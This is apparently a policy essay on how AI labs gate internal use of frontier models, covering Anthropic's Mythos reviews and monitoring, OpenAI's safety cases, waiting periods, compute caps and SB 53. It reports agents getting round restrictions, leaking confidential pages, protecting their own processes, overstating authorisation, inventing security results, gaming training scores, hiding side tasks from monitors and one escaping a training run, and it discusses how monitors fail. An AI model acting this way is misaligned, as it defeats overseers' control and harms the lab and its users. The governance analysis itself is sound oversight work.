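Anthropic learned from the incidents that agents most often tried to get around a restriction when they lacked access their task required, or when an outage or a bug stopped them from working. A lab can reduce such attempts by giving agents the access they need at the start and by training them to stop and report when they are blocked. This pattern would have been hard to establish without watching real work, because it depends partly on faults in a company's own systems.

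### A control written from experience

Agents had transferred data without authorisation by using outside services to create web pages that showed confidential information to employees. People outside the company could also open those pages. The transcripts showed no malicious intent. Anthropic responded to these cases by adding software to recognise such transfers, and controls at a proxy, a server that can inspect and block traffic on its way to the internet.

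The learning-first argument fits this case well. Someone writing rules in advance would have banned leaks, but might not have expected an agent to publish a web page because it was a convenient way to show its work to a colleague. The lab learned of this route by using the agent, and then closed it.

A cruder control could have worked even if nobody had predicted the route. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security programme, begun in early April, that set the company's computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. If employees' agents had worked under a similar rule from the start, they could not have used an outside page-building service until somebody approved it. The rule would also have blocked harmless services, and staff would have had to request each one they needed.

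Whether it was reasonable to learn from these leaks depends on how much harm a leak could do. Suppose there were 20 such pages, and an outsider would find one page in 100. The expected number of real leaks is 0.2. If the harm from a leak equals the benefit of using the model for five days, the expected loss is one day's use, about what the lab would lose from a 24-hour delay. If the harm equals 1,000 days' use, the expected loss is 200 days. Leaking a page with credentials for the systems that store model weights could easily do that much harm, since taking the page down would not recall a copy. The lab should therefore block access to such material before the pilot, and use the pilot to learn how best to handle ordinary documents.

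### What later models added

Anthropic said in April that it would repeat the review for future models. Its later system cards for Claude Mythos 5 (June) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) have no section on a review before internal use. Each of these models shares its weights with a more heavily safeguarded public version called Fable.

However, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a short section called "Pre-internal-deployment review process", so the review seems to have become a regular part of Anthropic's risk assessment. A risk report is also a better place to describe it than a system card, because some models never get a card. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were heavily using one such model for coding and agent work. For a model like this, a review before internal use may be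 the only check.

The cards do show what monitoring found once staff were using each model:

| Model | Date of card | Attempts to get around restrictions | Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | Less than 0.01% of monitored completions | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | Less than 0.01%, and about as often as Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
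| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Less than 0.01%, counting other rare permission problems | Low |

Anthropic found other problems in Mythos 5. In one case, agents accidentally given the same workspace shut down each other's processes and tried to protect their own. Mythos 5 sometimes read more permission into an instruction than the user had given, and occasionally invented information that mattered for security, such as the result of a check on a software package. Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 again found the model overstating what a user had authorised and, in very rare cases, starting other agents with permission checks switched off.

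Monitoring thus revealed a problem in early 2026 that later training had not removed by September. Learning did not fail completely, since the final version of Mythos Preview behaved much better than the early ones and the later models were more capable. But an upper limit that stays at 0.01% cannot show whether the true rate below it is rising or falling. A lab that wants to learn from its monitoring and let others judge the results should publish the actual rates and an estimate of how much the monitoring software misses.

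System cards are also not written to record what went wrong during development. Anthropic had Mythos Preview compare a draft of the Mythos 5 alignment assessment with the company's internal discussions. According to the resulting review, the assessment was fair, but it covered the model as released and did not describe every problem that staff had found and fixed during development. Problems of this kind are the most important ones for internal use, because employees work with the versions that still have them.

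### OpenAI's checks at each stage

OpenAI followed a similar course with its long-running model, which it opened to limited internal use, paused, and then restored with new safeguards. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that the model's earlier mathematical work led to the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The pause therefore took a valuable tool away from OpenAI's researchers, and the persistence that made the model useful had also caused the safety failures.

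In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI turned its attention to an earlier stage. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing a model internally grow with the model's abilities, and says that standards for monitoring, alignment and security must stay ahead of those risks. During its two-week pause in training, OpenAI attacked its own research environments to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring to more of those environments.

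The table compares the main checks that the two companies had described by the autumn:

| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Research training and testing | Software that can block an escape attempt, end the task and alert a person | Chain-of-thought monitoring when the most capable models use tools, and a pause unless staff quickly rule out a severe alert |
| Internal use | A short review before agents can use the model, then monitoring, with blocking for the most autonomous agents | For the long-running model, limited access and a monitor that can pause a session |
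| External use | An alignment assessment, and filters against dangerous requests | Safeguards that depend on which capability thresholds a model has reached |

Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview between the first two stages, so the review could not protect anyone from a model still in testing. Anthropic concedes that its security work in the spring overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but usually had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

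For internal use, the most important difference between the two monitors is when they can act. The software that produced Mythos Preview's figures read transcripts after the event, while OpenAI's session monitor can stop an agent partway through a task. A lab that can do this can accept more risk in a pilot, as long as the monitor detects problems in time.

### Whether the gate can stop a model

The research leaders who reviewed the findings on Mythos Preview had a strong interest in using the model, though they also knew the most about it. In its account of the review, Anthropic does not say that anyone outside the company had a vote, or name a result that would have kept staff from using the model. An attempt to steal weights presumably would have. But the team found that the model was more able to act covertly and tended to misreport work, and neither finding stopped Anthropic from giving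 staff access or, as far as its account shows, led it to limit that access.

The only review that Anthropic has described in detail ended in approval. One approval proves little, because a good review should approve an acceptable model. But there is no public case of such a review keeping a model from staff, which makes these reviews hard to distinguish from a formality.

Anthropic has accepted delays elsewhere. It reports that in February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing the model learn to game the scoring of its work. In April it stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month. It found faults in more than 10% of them and did not use those again until they were fixed. That spring the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set strict conditions that each team had to meet before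 returning to its old job.

These gates worked better because they had conditions and visibly held things back. But they also show how a gate can let problems through. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left the faulty environments in use for longer. A tired team at the end of a 24-hour review could easily do the same, so the team should need agreement from someone who did not run the tests before dismissing a serious warning.

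After a review, leadership could also approve a model for limited use rather than banning it or allowing general use. For example, the model might be allowed to read code but not change it, or to run as an agent only while a person watches. The result on covert side tasks would have been a good reason to limit Mythos Preview this way. Anthropic could have required live monitoring of every agent that could change important systems, then lifted the requirement once it had enough evidence from use.

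### Widening access by steps

Access to Mythos Preview widened in at least one clear step, from the testing group to the wider staff. Users then gradually gave the model more freedom because it had been reliable. Anthropic presents this as a natural result of good experience and does not say that anyone had to approve it. The company recognises that more capable models give people an incentive to watch less closely. Trust based on many successes can therefore increase even as a single failure becomes more damaging.

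Anthropic says that by early April its staff were running autonomous agents on a scale that its usual access controls and monitoring were not built for. The company responded by reducing the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Withdrawing access is harder than granting it gradually, because people may already depend on the permissions being removed.

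A lab can set the length of each step in advance. Suppose it wants to be fairly confident that severe incidents occur in fewer than one in 100,000 completions before it lets agents change shared code. It then needs about 300,000 completions without a severe incident. Twenty people who each generate 1,500 completions a day would take ten days to produce them, and 200 people would take one day. But if staff read the monitor's alerts a day late, the larger group will generate another 300,000 completions before anyone reacts, compared with 30,000 for the smaller group. This is a reason to start small even when a lab is in a hurry.

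The count should start again when the model or its permissions change substantially. Anthropic applied its 24-hour window to the first deployable version of Mythos Preview, then adjusted the training several times. The changes seem to have made the model safer, but a later version can also be worse, and the company could not tell that from an earlier version's clean record.

#### How much a clean record is worth

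A clean record at one step is good evidence for taking the next only if the monitor would have detected a problem. If the monitor catches one severe incident in four, the lab needs four times as many clean completions as it would with a perfect monitor, or 1.2 million in the example. If a model can reliably evade the monitor, no number of clean completions is enough.

Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic (2026) corrected its risk update on Mythos Preview three days after publication to make clear that testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. At the end of August, the company said it had extended offline monitoring to most of the internal agent use it had not yet covered. It was still building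 controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

A control can also fail for a long time without anyone noticing. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters for chemical and biological risks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's report. A review before internal use should therefore test the monitor as well as the model, for instance by planting a few known violations and counting the alerts.

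METR's October assessment gives further reason for caution. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July. But they credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

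Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. OpenAI's monitoring has weaknesses too. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR found several new vulnerabilities in it during a trial exercise.

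If early use is safe mainly because the model's abilities are limited, a lab cannot assume the same of its next model. Staged access worked tolerably well for Mythos Preview partly because the model's attempts were clumsy and its mistakes were mostly recoverable. A more capable model could pass the same 24-hour review, produce the same clean record and be much more dangerous. The lab would need either stronger evidence about the model's intentions or tighter limits on what it can reach, and should decide which before giving staff access.

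Outsiders are now better able to check this. Since 15 October, six METR staff have had nearly the same access to Anthropic's internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. They could compare a review's findings with what Anthropic's employees later experienced, and say publicly if Anthropic opened a model to employees despite a serious warning. That would give Anthropic more reason to avoid a bad approval, though it would still make the decision.

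## Waiting periods and safety cases as conditions for internal use

Anthropic itself chose to test Mythos Preview for one day before staff could use it. A binding rule could instead set a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which staff may not use a model for some or all purposes. It could also bar use of the model until reviewers accept a safety case for it. Labs and outside writers proposed both kinds of rule in the second half of 2026. Most of them wanted to slow the automation of AI research. A rule can serve that aim without doing much to establish whether a model is safe to use, and vice versa.

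### What the proposals block

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Anna Wang (2026) proposes that staff not use a checkpoint for anything except safety testing until the developer has filed its hash with an auditor and waited a set number of days. The hash, a short string calculated from the exact weights, identifies the checkpoint. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models have problems that take longer to find, such as faults that appear only in long tasks or when many agents work together.

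Dario Amodei's proposal covers fewer uses. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would include a waiting period before a lab could use a significantly more capable model to improve later frontier models. The period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

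Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not apply the model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", according to the commitment quoted in Olle Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, suggests that labs wait much longer, perhaps nine months after a model finishes training, before using it for AI research and development.

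In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, Jacob Brinton argues that labs should use only publicly released models for internal research and development. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) adds a waiting period in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposing that the public should have had a model for at least 90 days before labs use it to help build its successor.

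To compare these rules, suppose that a lab finished training a model and filed the model's hash on 24 February 2026, then released it publicly on 1 June.

| Rule | Use it blocks | Clock starts | Length | Blocked use could begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Everything except safety testing | Filing of the hash | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | 6 March (10 days) or 25 May (90 days) |
| Amodei's proposed law | Improving future frontier models | End of training | 60 to 90 days | 25 April to 25 May |
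| Anthropic's experiment | Capabilities research | End of training | 14 days | 10 March |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI research and development | End of training | About nine months | 24 November |
| Brinton | Internal research and development | No clock | Until public release | 1 June |
| Patel | Building a successor | Public release | 90 days | 30 August |

Wang's is the only one of these rules that delays all internal deployment. The others would have allowed staff to use the model to answer email or handle customer records on 24 February. A ban on AI research does not prevent the leaks and deletions that an agent doing this work can cause.

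#### When the clock starts

Anthropic kept adjusting Mythos Preview's training after staff began using the model on 24 February, so a waiting period that starts when training ends also needs a rule for what staff may do with earlier checkpoints. Anthropic's 14-day commitment, as Häggström quotes it, doesn't mention them. Read literally, it would let researchers use an early checkpoint for capabilities research for weeks, then make them stop for 14 days once training ended.

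Wang avoids this by applying the waiting period to each checkpoint separately, starting when the lab files it. With a 10-day wait, a checkpoint filed on 14 February would be available to staff from 24 February, and the final one from 6 March.

This creates a problem with repairs. Suppose testers find a fault on the eighth day and the lab retrains the model to remove it. The repaired checkpoint has a new hash, so its wait starts over, which gives the lab a reason to decide that the fault is tolerable. Wang mentions that the lab could count from an earlier checkpoint if it is similar enough to the one the lab finally uses. Small repairs would then not restart the wait, but somebody would have to judge what counts as similar.

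#### Which models it covers

Wang's rule would cover a family of models as soon as any checkpoint in it was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Using that model as the baseline prevents a lab from avoiding the wait through a series of small improvements. Suppose "substantially" means five points on some index of ability, and a lab then trains a series of models that each improve on the one before by two points. The third would have to wait, because it is six points above the last model that did. If the rule compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, none of them would have to wait.

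Models below a minimum level of ability would be exempt, and a developer that wrongly said a model was not covered would pay a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could let staff use one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage. A public body would later confirm or revoke the permission.

### How much a wait slows research

A lab that has to wait keeps working with its previous model, so it loses less time than the length of the wait suggests. Suppose research goes at speed *s*₁ with the old model and would go at speed *s*₂ with the new one. During a wait of *T* days, the lab does *T* × *s*₁ of work when it could have done *T* × *s*₂, and afterwards it makes up the difference at the new speed. The next model is therefore late by

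*T* × (1 − *s*₁/*s*₂)

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 60-day wait delays its successor by 30 days. If the new model makes research only 10% faster, the delay is about five and a half days.

The formula applies only while building a successor takes longer than the wait. If research becomes fast enough for a lab to train several new models within 60 days, the wait keeps the lab several models behind, and it loses more.

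The AI Futures Project has estimated the effects with a much more detailed forecasting model. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the results for three measures. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Assumptions | Estimated delay |
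|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | Starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months. Automation of nearly all white-collar work: about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | Applies throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks for the same milestones |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days |
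| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock's calculation | Superintelligence: 126 days |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock's calculation | Superintelligence: 37 days |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and he calls the assumptions for the 60 to 90-day wait generous. Amodei's version would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a lab could use small improvements immediately and lose less time. Gould and Bostock's results rely on the same forecasting model as Lifland's, so an error in it would affect both, and their results do not independently confirm his.

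Gould and Bostock attribute the small effect to the best model already in use being only slightly worse than the new one. They find that a 60-day wait adds about four months before critical capabilities, and compare this with Amodei's earlier essay on pacing, which said an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

#### Delaying training instead

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks to work on security and alignment. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Lifland estimates that every two or three weeks of delay postpones dangerous capabilities by about one day, though he thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect. Researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, so the run begins with better methods than it would have had.

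Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this build-up of unused methods a software overhang. The overhang could cause a sudden burst of progress once training resumes, and a rival could steal the methods in the meantime. For the same reason, Wang would not restrict training, and also worries that developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing if each one they filed delayed further training.

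### What a lab learns while it waits

How much a lab learns during a waiting period depends on how it uses the model in that time. Wang's rule allows only testing. A ten-day wait would give testers time for the long agent sessions that Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview mostly lacked, but employees would not use the model for ordinary work until the wait ended.

Anthropic's experiment allows such work from the start, so the company can spend the 14 days watching how a model behaves in less sensitive jobs before using it for the research that shapes its successor. This is staged access with a fixed date for one step, precaution-first about capabilities research and learning-first about everything else. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a note by a member of the AI Futures Project, favors roughly this sequence. It says that internal use may help a lab assess a model's alignment,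 but suggests starting in settings with lower stakes than AI research.

However, the commitment does not oblige Anthropic to test anything during the 14 days, and researchers may use the model from the fifteenth day even if test results are bad. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would have the same weakness on its own, which is presumably one reason his proposed law also includes separate risk assessments.

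A lab learns nothing about a new model by delaying pretraining, because the model does not exist yet. But the delay can give the lab time to repair the systems that will hold the model, and the incidents of July and September suggest that these repairs are worth making. Anthropic's six-week delay may therefore improve safety even if it barely affects when dangerous capabilities arrive.

A nine-month wait allows a model to spend months in public use before it helps with research. Lifland and colleagues also value the wait regardless of what is learned during it, because it delays the opportunity for a model capable of sabotaging AI research and giving its successor its own goals to do so.

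### Making use depend on evidence

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that labs should produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Unlike a waiting period, this condition does not expire after a set number of days. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and accepts that a comparable standard is hard to reach for AI, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is difficult to foresee.

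卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure:

1. The team in charge of a run writes the case. It has to cover the measures that keep training from producing misaligned behaviour, the sandbox and the systems around it, and live monitoring.
2. A colleague from outside the team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The team has to respond.
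3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run.
4. If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI also keeps a plan for pausing every affected run if a new flaw undermines the case.

The dissent report is a good idea because a safety case can look strong while resting on an assumption that nobody has checked. Suppose a sandbox fails in 1 of every 20 escape attempts and a monitor misses 1 attempt in 10. If the two failures are independent, an agent gets out unnoticed in 1 attempt in 200. But if the attempts clever enough to beat the sandbox are also the ones the monitor misses, the figure could be as high as 1 in 20. A safety case that assumed independence could therefore understate the risk by a factor of ten, even if both failure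 rates were correct.

The procedure also has gaps. It governs training and would need a further step to cover the start of internal use, although it does ask for tamper-proof records of what agents do in internal use. Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The automatic pause works only if it is engineered well, and eight days before OpenAI published the guidelines, a similar mechanism failed to stop the training run from which an agent escaped.

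#### Blocking internal use on grounds of risk

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, would apply a condition of this kind to internal deployment itself. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026) reports that he would rather slow AI development by blocking internal deployment than by restricting computing power, mostly as part of a regime based on risk assessments. Under such a regime, a lab would have to keep a model from its staff until it could show that the model's risk was acceptable. A waiting period cannot ensure this, because it ends on the same day whatever the tests find. A risk-based rule can also let a clearly safe model through sooner.

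The AI Futures Project disagrees, at least for now, and set out its position in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Its other writing explains why it prefers simpler rules. Lifland argues that, given the state of the science of risk assessment, decisions to block a model will inevitably involve contested judgement calls. Lifland and colleagues say that a system of outside risk assessors would take longer to prepare than other options and would be hard to run competently. They also think a malicious or incompetent government could abuse such a system more easily, because the assessments are subjective.

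They give the example of a rule that companies must keep existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, below 1% per month. A lab that stayed at that limit for a year would accumulate a risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99^12). Regulators would therefore have good reason to care whether a lab's monthly risk was 0.5% or 2%, but no existing test can distinguish the two. An auditor can, however, check whether a lab has waited 90 days.

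But the same post calls a well-run limit on risk its best guess at the ideal regime, so the project and Hubinger differ less about the goal than about what regulators can manage today. The two approaches combine easily for internal use. A rule could set a minimum number of days before staff get access, so that a lab in a hurry cannot skip the testing or rush its safety case. It could also require an outside reviewer to accept a short safety case first, so that a bad model does not go into use merely because enough time has passed.

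### Capping computing power

The AI Futures Project's preferred measure would let labs use any model they liked. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research. In their illustration, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this would most likely still be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to put something more durable in place.

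A year is several times what the same group expects from a 60 to 90-day wait, although the milestones are not identical. The cap takes effect immediately and restricts every input that needs chips, including experiments, training and AI research assistants, while a wait restricts only the newest assistant.

Even so, Lifland and Dean find the choice close. They consider caps about as good as deployment lags or slightly better, but say they may change their minds. They would ideally combine the two to get the cap's immediate effect and the lag's long-term effect. If one proves much easier to pass, they would support that one.

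Gan gives some reason to doubt that cutting capabilities research adds much to moving computing power from customers to safety research. In the main scenario, the best tested rule that does both lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one percentage point more than moving computing power alone. This result assumes one particular limit on how much service customers can lose and one set of assumptions about how safety research works.

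For internal deployment, a cap has the more basic limitation that it does not require anyone to check a model. A lab at 15% could still give an untested agent access to its training code an hour after training ended. It would have fewer such agents, which reduces some of the risk, but one agent is enough to insert a hidden flaw.

### Whether 14 days is worth having

Häggström calls Anthropic's offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He calculates that the commitment would gain 84 days (6 × 14) if six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic loses the ability to stop its models, and if no progress happens during each wait. He considers both assumptions favourable to Anthropic, and the forecasts support him on the second, since research continues with the previous model. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days is less than half of his.

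The experiment therefore does little to slow AI. Lifland, however, calls the effect "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique. By his estimates, a 14-day wait kept up throughout would delay AI progress by more than Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining. Anthropic has to work out which models count, which work counts as capabilities research and how to keep researchers from using the wrong model. A law requiring a 90-day wait would raise the same questions, so it would help to have answers.

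Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless OpenAI and other competitors do the same. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that.

A longer wait is not always better, either. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that pausing completely too early could mean losing information about when slowing down will matter most. It favors limits that regulators can tighten or loosen as they learn. Amodei's proposal to let an agency lengthen the wait fits this advice, provided the agency learns of danger in time to do so.

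### Exempting safety work

Every rule in the table allows some safety work, but the kind differs. Wang exempts safety *testing*, in which people study the new model. Anthropic's commitment bars only capabilities research, so it also allows safety *research* done by the new model itself.

Much of that work also improves capabilities. If a model finds and repairs faulty training environments, for example, later models will cheat less and learn more. Larsen and Dean would therefore classify any work that advances capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, but they admit that the boundary is hard to define. A lab in a hurry would prefer a narrower definition of capabilities research, under which much of its research could continue during the waiting period.

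Exempting safety research from the waiting period is also a drawback if the wait is meant to protect against sabotage. The wait matters at least as much for safety research as for capabilities research, because an agent doing safety research may write the monitors and tests for later models.

Lifland and colleagues suggest that a lab publish all code and results produced with the computing power it reserves for safety, with limited exceptions. The lab would then gain little by disguising valuable capabilities work as safety work, because its rivals could read it. The same condition could apply to safety research with a model that is still in its waiting period, though some results, such as ways to evade a monitor, would have to stay private.

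### Checking that a lab has waited

A filed hash proves that a particular set of weights existed by a certain date. It does not prove that nobody is running them. Lifland lists what an auditor would need to establish:

- None of the company's internal work runs on a restricted model.
- The auditor can tell internal work from work for customers.
- Nobody brings in research done through a model's public version, or through another company's model.
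- The auditor knows about all of the company's chips.

The last of these is probably the hardest, because a restricted model could run on machines that do not appear in the records.

*Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* (Tang, 2026) describes a related problem. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, points out that no outsider can confirm that the model an inspector tested is the one a lab is running, or that the transcripts are complete, so even an excellent safety case could describe the wrong model.

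Cryptography may eventually help. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model, much as a hash does, and then prove mathematically that a given response came from exactly that model. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with pacing rules. For example, an auditor could randomly sample internal requests and ask for proof that an older, permitted model had answered each one. But the auditor would still have to know that the list of requests was complete, so this would not remove the need to account for the chips.

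Verification between countries is also far from ready. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools could not be deployed today, and that a treaty to pause training would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Within one country, an auditor with access to a company's offices and records has an easier job. The website version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* argues that auditors could limit the error in a company's reported use of computing power to about 6%, even if the company tried hard to mislead them. That may be good enough for a cap, but it is less reassuring for a waiting period, because 6% of a large lab's computing power could run a great many copies of a restricted model.

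The website also warns that executives could lie, and that employees could break the rule without their leaders' knowledge. Staff who would have to take part in the deception are therefore an important safeguard, and they can enforce a simple rule more easily. It is much easier for an employee to see that a colleague is using a model barred until 25 May than to judge whether a use was consistent with a long safety case.

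### Rivals that do not wait

A lab that waits alone gives its competitors time to gain ground, and Amodei's reluctance to adopt a 60-to-90-day wait unilaterally reflects this. If a law imposed the same wait on every American lab, their relative positions would stay roughly the same, and the remaining worry would be that China gains ground. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, so a two-month delay would use up a quarter to half of it.

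That overstates the loss if Chinese developers depend partly on American progress. Lifland and colleagues argue that slower American labs would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, rather than a lead of a few months. As AI takes over more of the research, computing power increasingly determines how much research a country can do. Parrack also considers how this advantage could fail, for instance if China pooled its computing power and American companies did not, or if export controls on chips broke down.

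*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a similar answer from Amodei, that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. If so, it can accept a 60-day wait, and the case for requiring the wait by law is stronger than the case for letting each lab choose.

A single lab could also wait without committing to fall behind its rivals. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends limited pauses in which a company stops capabilities work, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if its rivals do not follow. A company can define such a pause in terms of its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else. Anthropic could likewise adopt a longer waiting period of 60 days for one model and say in advance what it would do if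 OpenAI did not match it. Irving concedes that it may be unclear whether rivals are responding, and that companies do not usually act on ambiguous evidence.

### The gap between internal and public models

A rule that delays only public release widens the gap between what a lab uses and what everyone else can see. Brinton estimated this gap for Anthropic from a METR chart, which dates each internal model from when most employees could use it. Between late February and late September 2026, the best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of the best public one on the chart's capability index, AECI. The average was 5.4 after accounting for the period when Anthropic had to withdraw its public Fable model. Index points do not translate directly into months or danger, and seven months of data from one company cannot show a long-term trend.

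Patel expects the gap to grow. If progress speeds up, the same number of weeks between internal use and release means a larger difference in ability. The delay may also get longer, since release requires filters, legal work and training for ordinary customers' tasks, none of which helps a lab build its next model. A lab that expects to profit most from reaching superintelligence first has less and less reason to prepare its models for release.

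*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap between internal and public deployment is dangerous in itself. An AI that could take over would have got its goals from the model that built it, so the important decision would have been made inside the lab before anyone debated the AI's release. Delaying release also leaves the public and governments less able to understand what is coming, and keeps the most capable models in a few hands. The note therefore tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless the lab also delays development and internal use. Its view was that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

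Patel acknowledges that public release has drawbacks. It gives criminals access, and keeping a model private for a time probably reduces the short-term risk of catastrophic misuse. Competitors can also use a public model for their own AI research or train cheaper models to imitate it, which Patel considers possibly the largest drawback. Filters that refuse requests for frontier AI research would reduce this problem, and Patel would allow them.

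A waiting period for internal use lets a lab sell a model to customers before its own researchers can use it to build the next one. Brinton and Patel would require that order. Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to build its own successor, because that use requires the lab to solve the same problems as public release, and some harder ones.

This is persuasive about misalignment but less so about misuse. A model that gives good advice on making a biological weapon is much less dangerous when 50 vetted researchers can use it than when millions of strangers can. Under Brinton's rule, a lab with such a model would have to release it or give up using it for research. A strict release rule would also encourage labs to rush, since the sooner they released a model, the sooner their researchers could use it. Patel says labs should still take the time to build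 proper safeguards, but a lab competing to build the next model would have a strong reason to spend less time on them.

The lab might not learn what it most needs to know from public use, either. Patel would let Anthropic use Mythos for AI research once the public had had access to Fable, its more heavily safeguarded version, for long enough. Customers would find many faults in 90 days, but they could not find out how Mythos behaves when it can edit the code that trains its successor, because none of them would have given it that access.

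## What laws and proposed laws ask about internal use

The labs wrote most of the rules described so far and can rewrite them, but laws are harder to change. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all cover internal use to some extent, mostly by requiring companies to assess and report its risks. None of them clearly requires a lab to get outside approval before its staff start using a model.

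### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

Each of these companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI laws, requires the framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". The framework must also cover catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models". A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

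The safeguard review is the closest SB 53 comes to a duty before internal use, because it is part of deciding whether to use a model extensively. But the company decides what the review involves and which results would stop it from using the model. The law also doesn't define "extensively", so a pilot with 50 engineers might not count. If a company's framework sets strict conditions for internal use, SB 53 obliges the company to follow them, but the company may remove them if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

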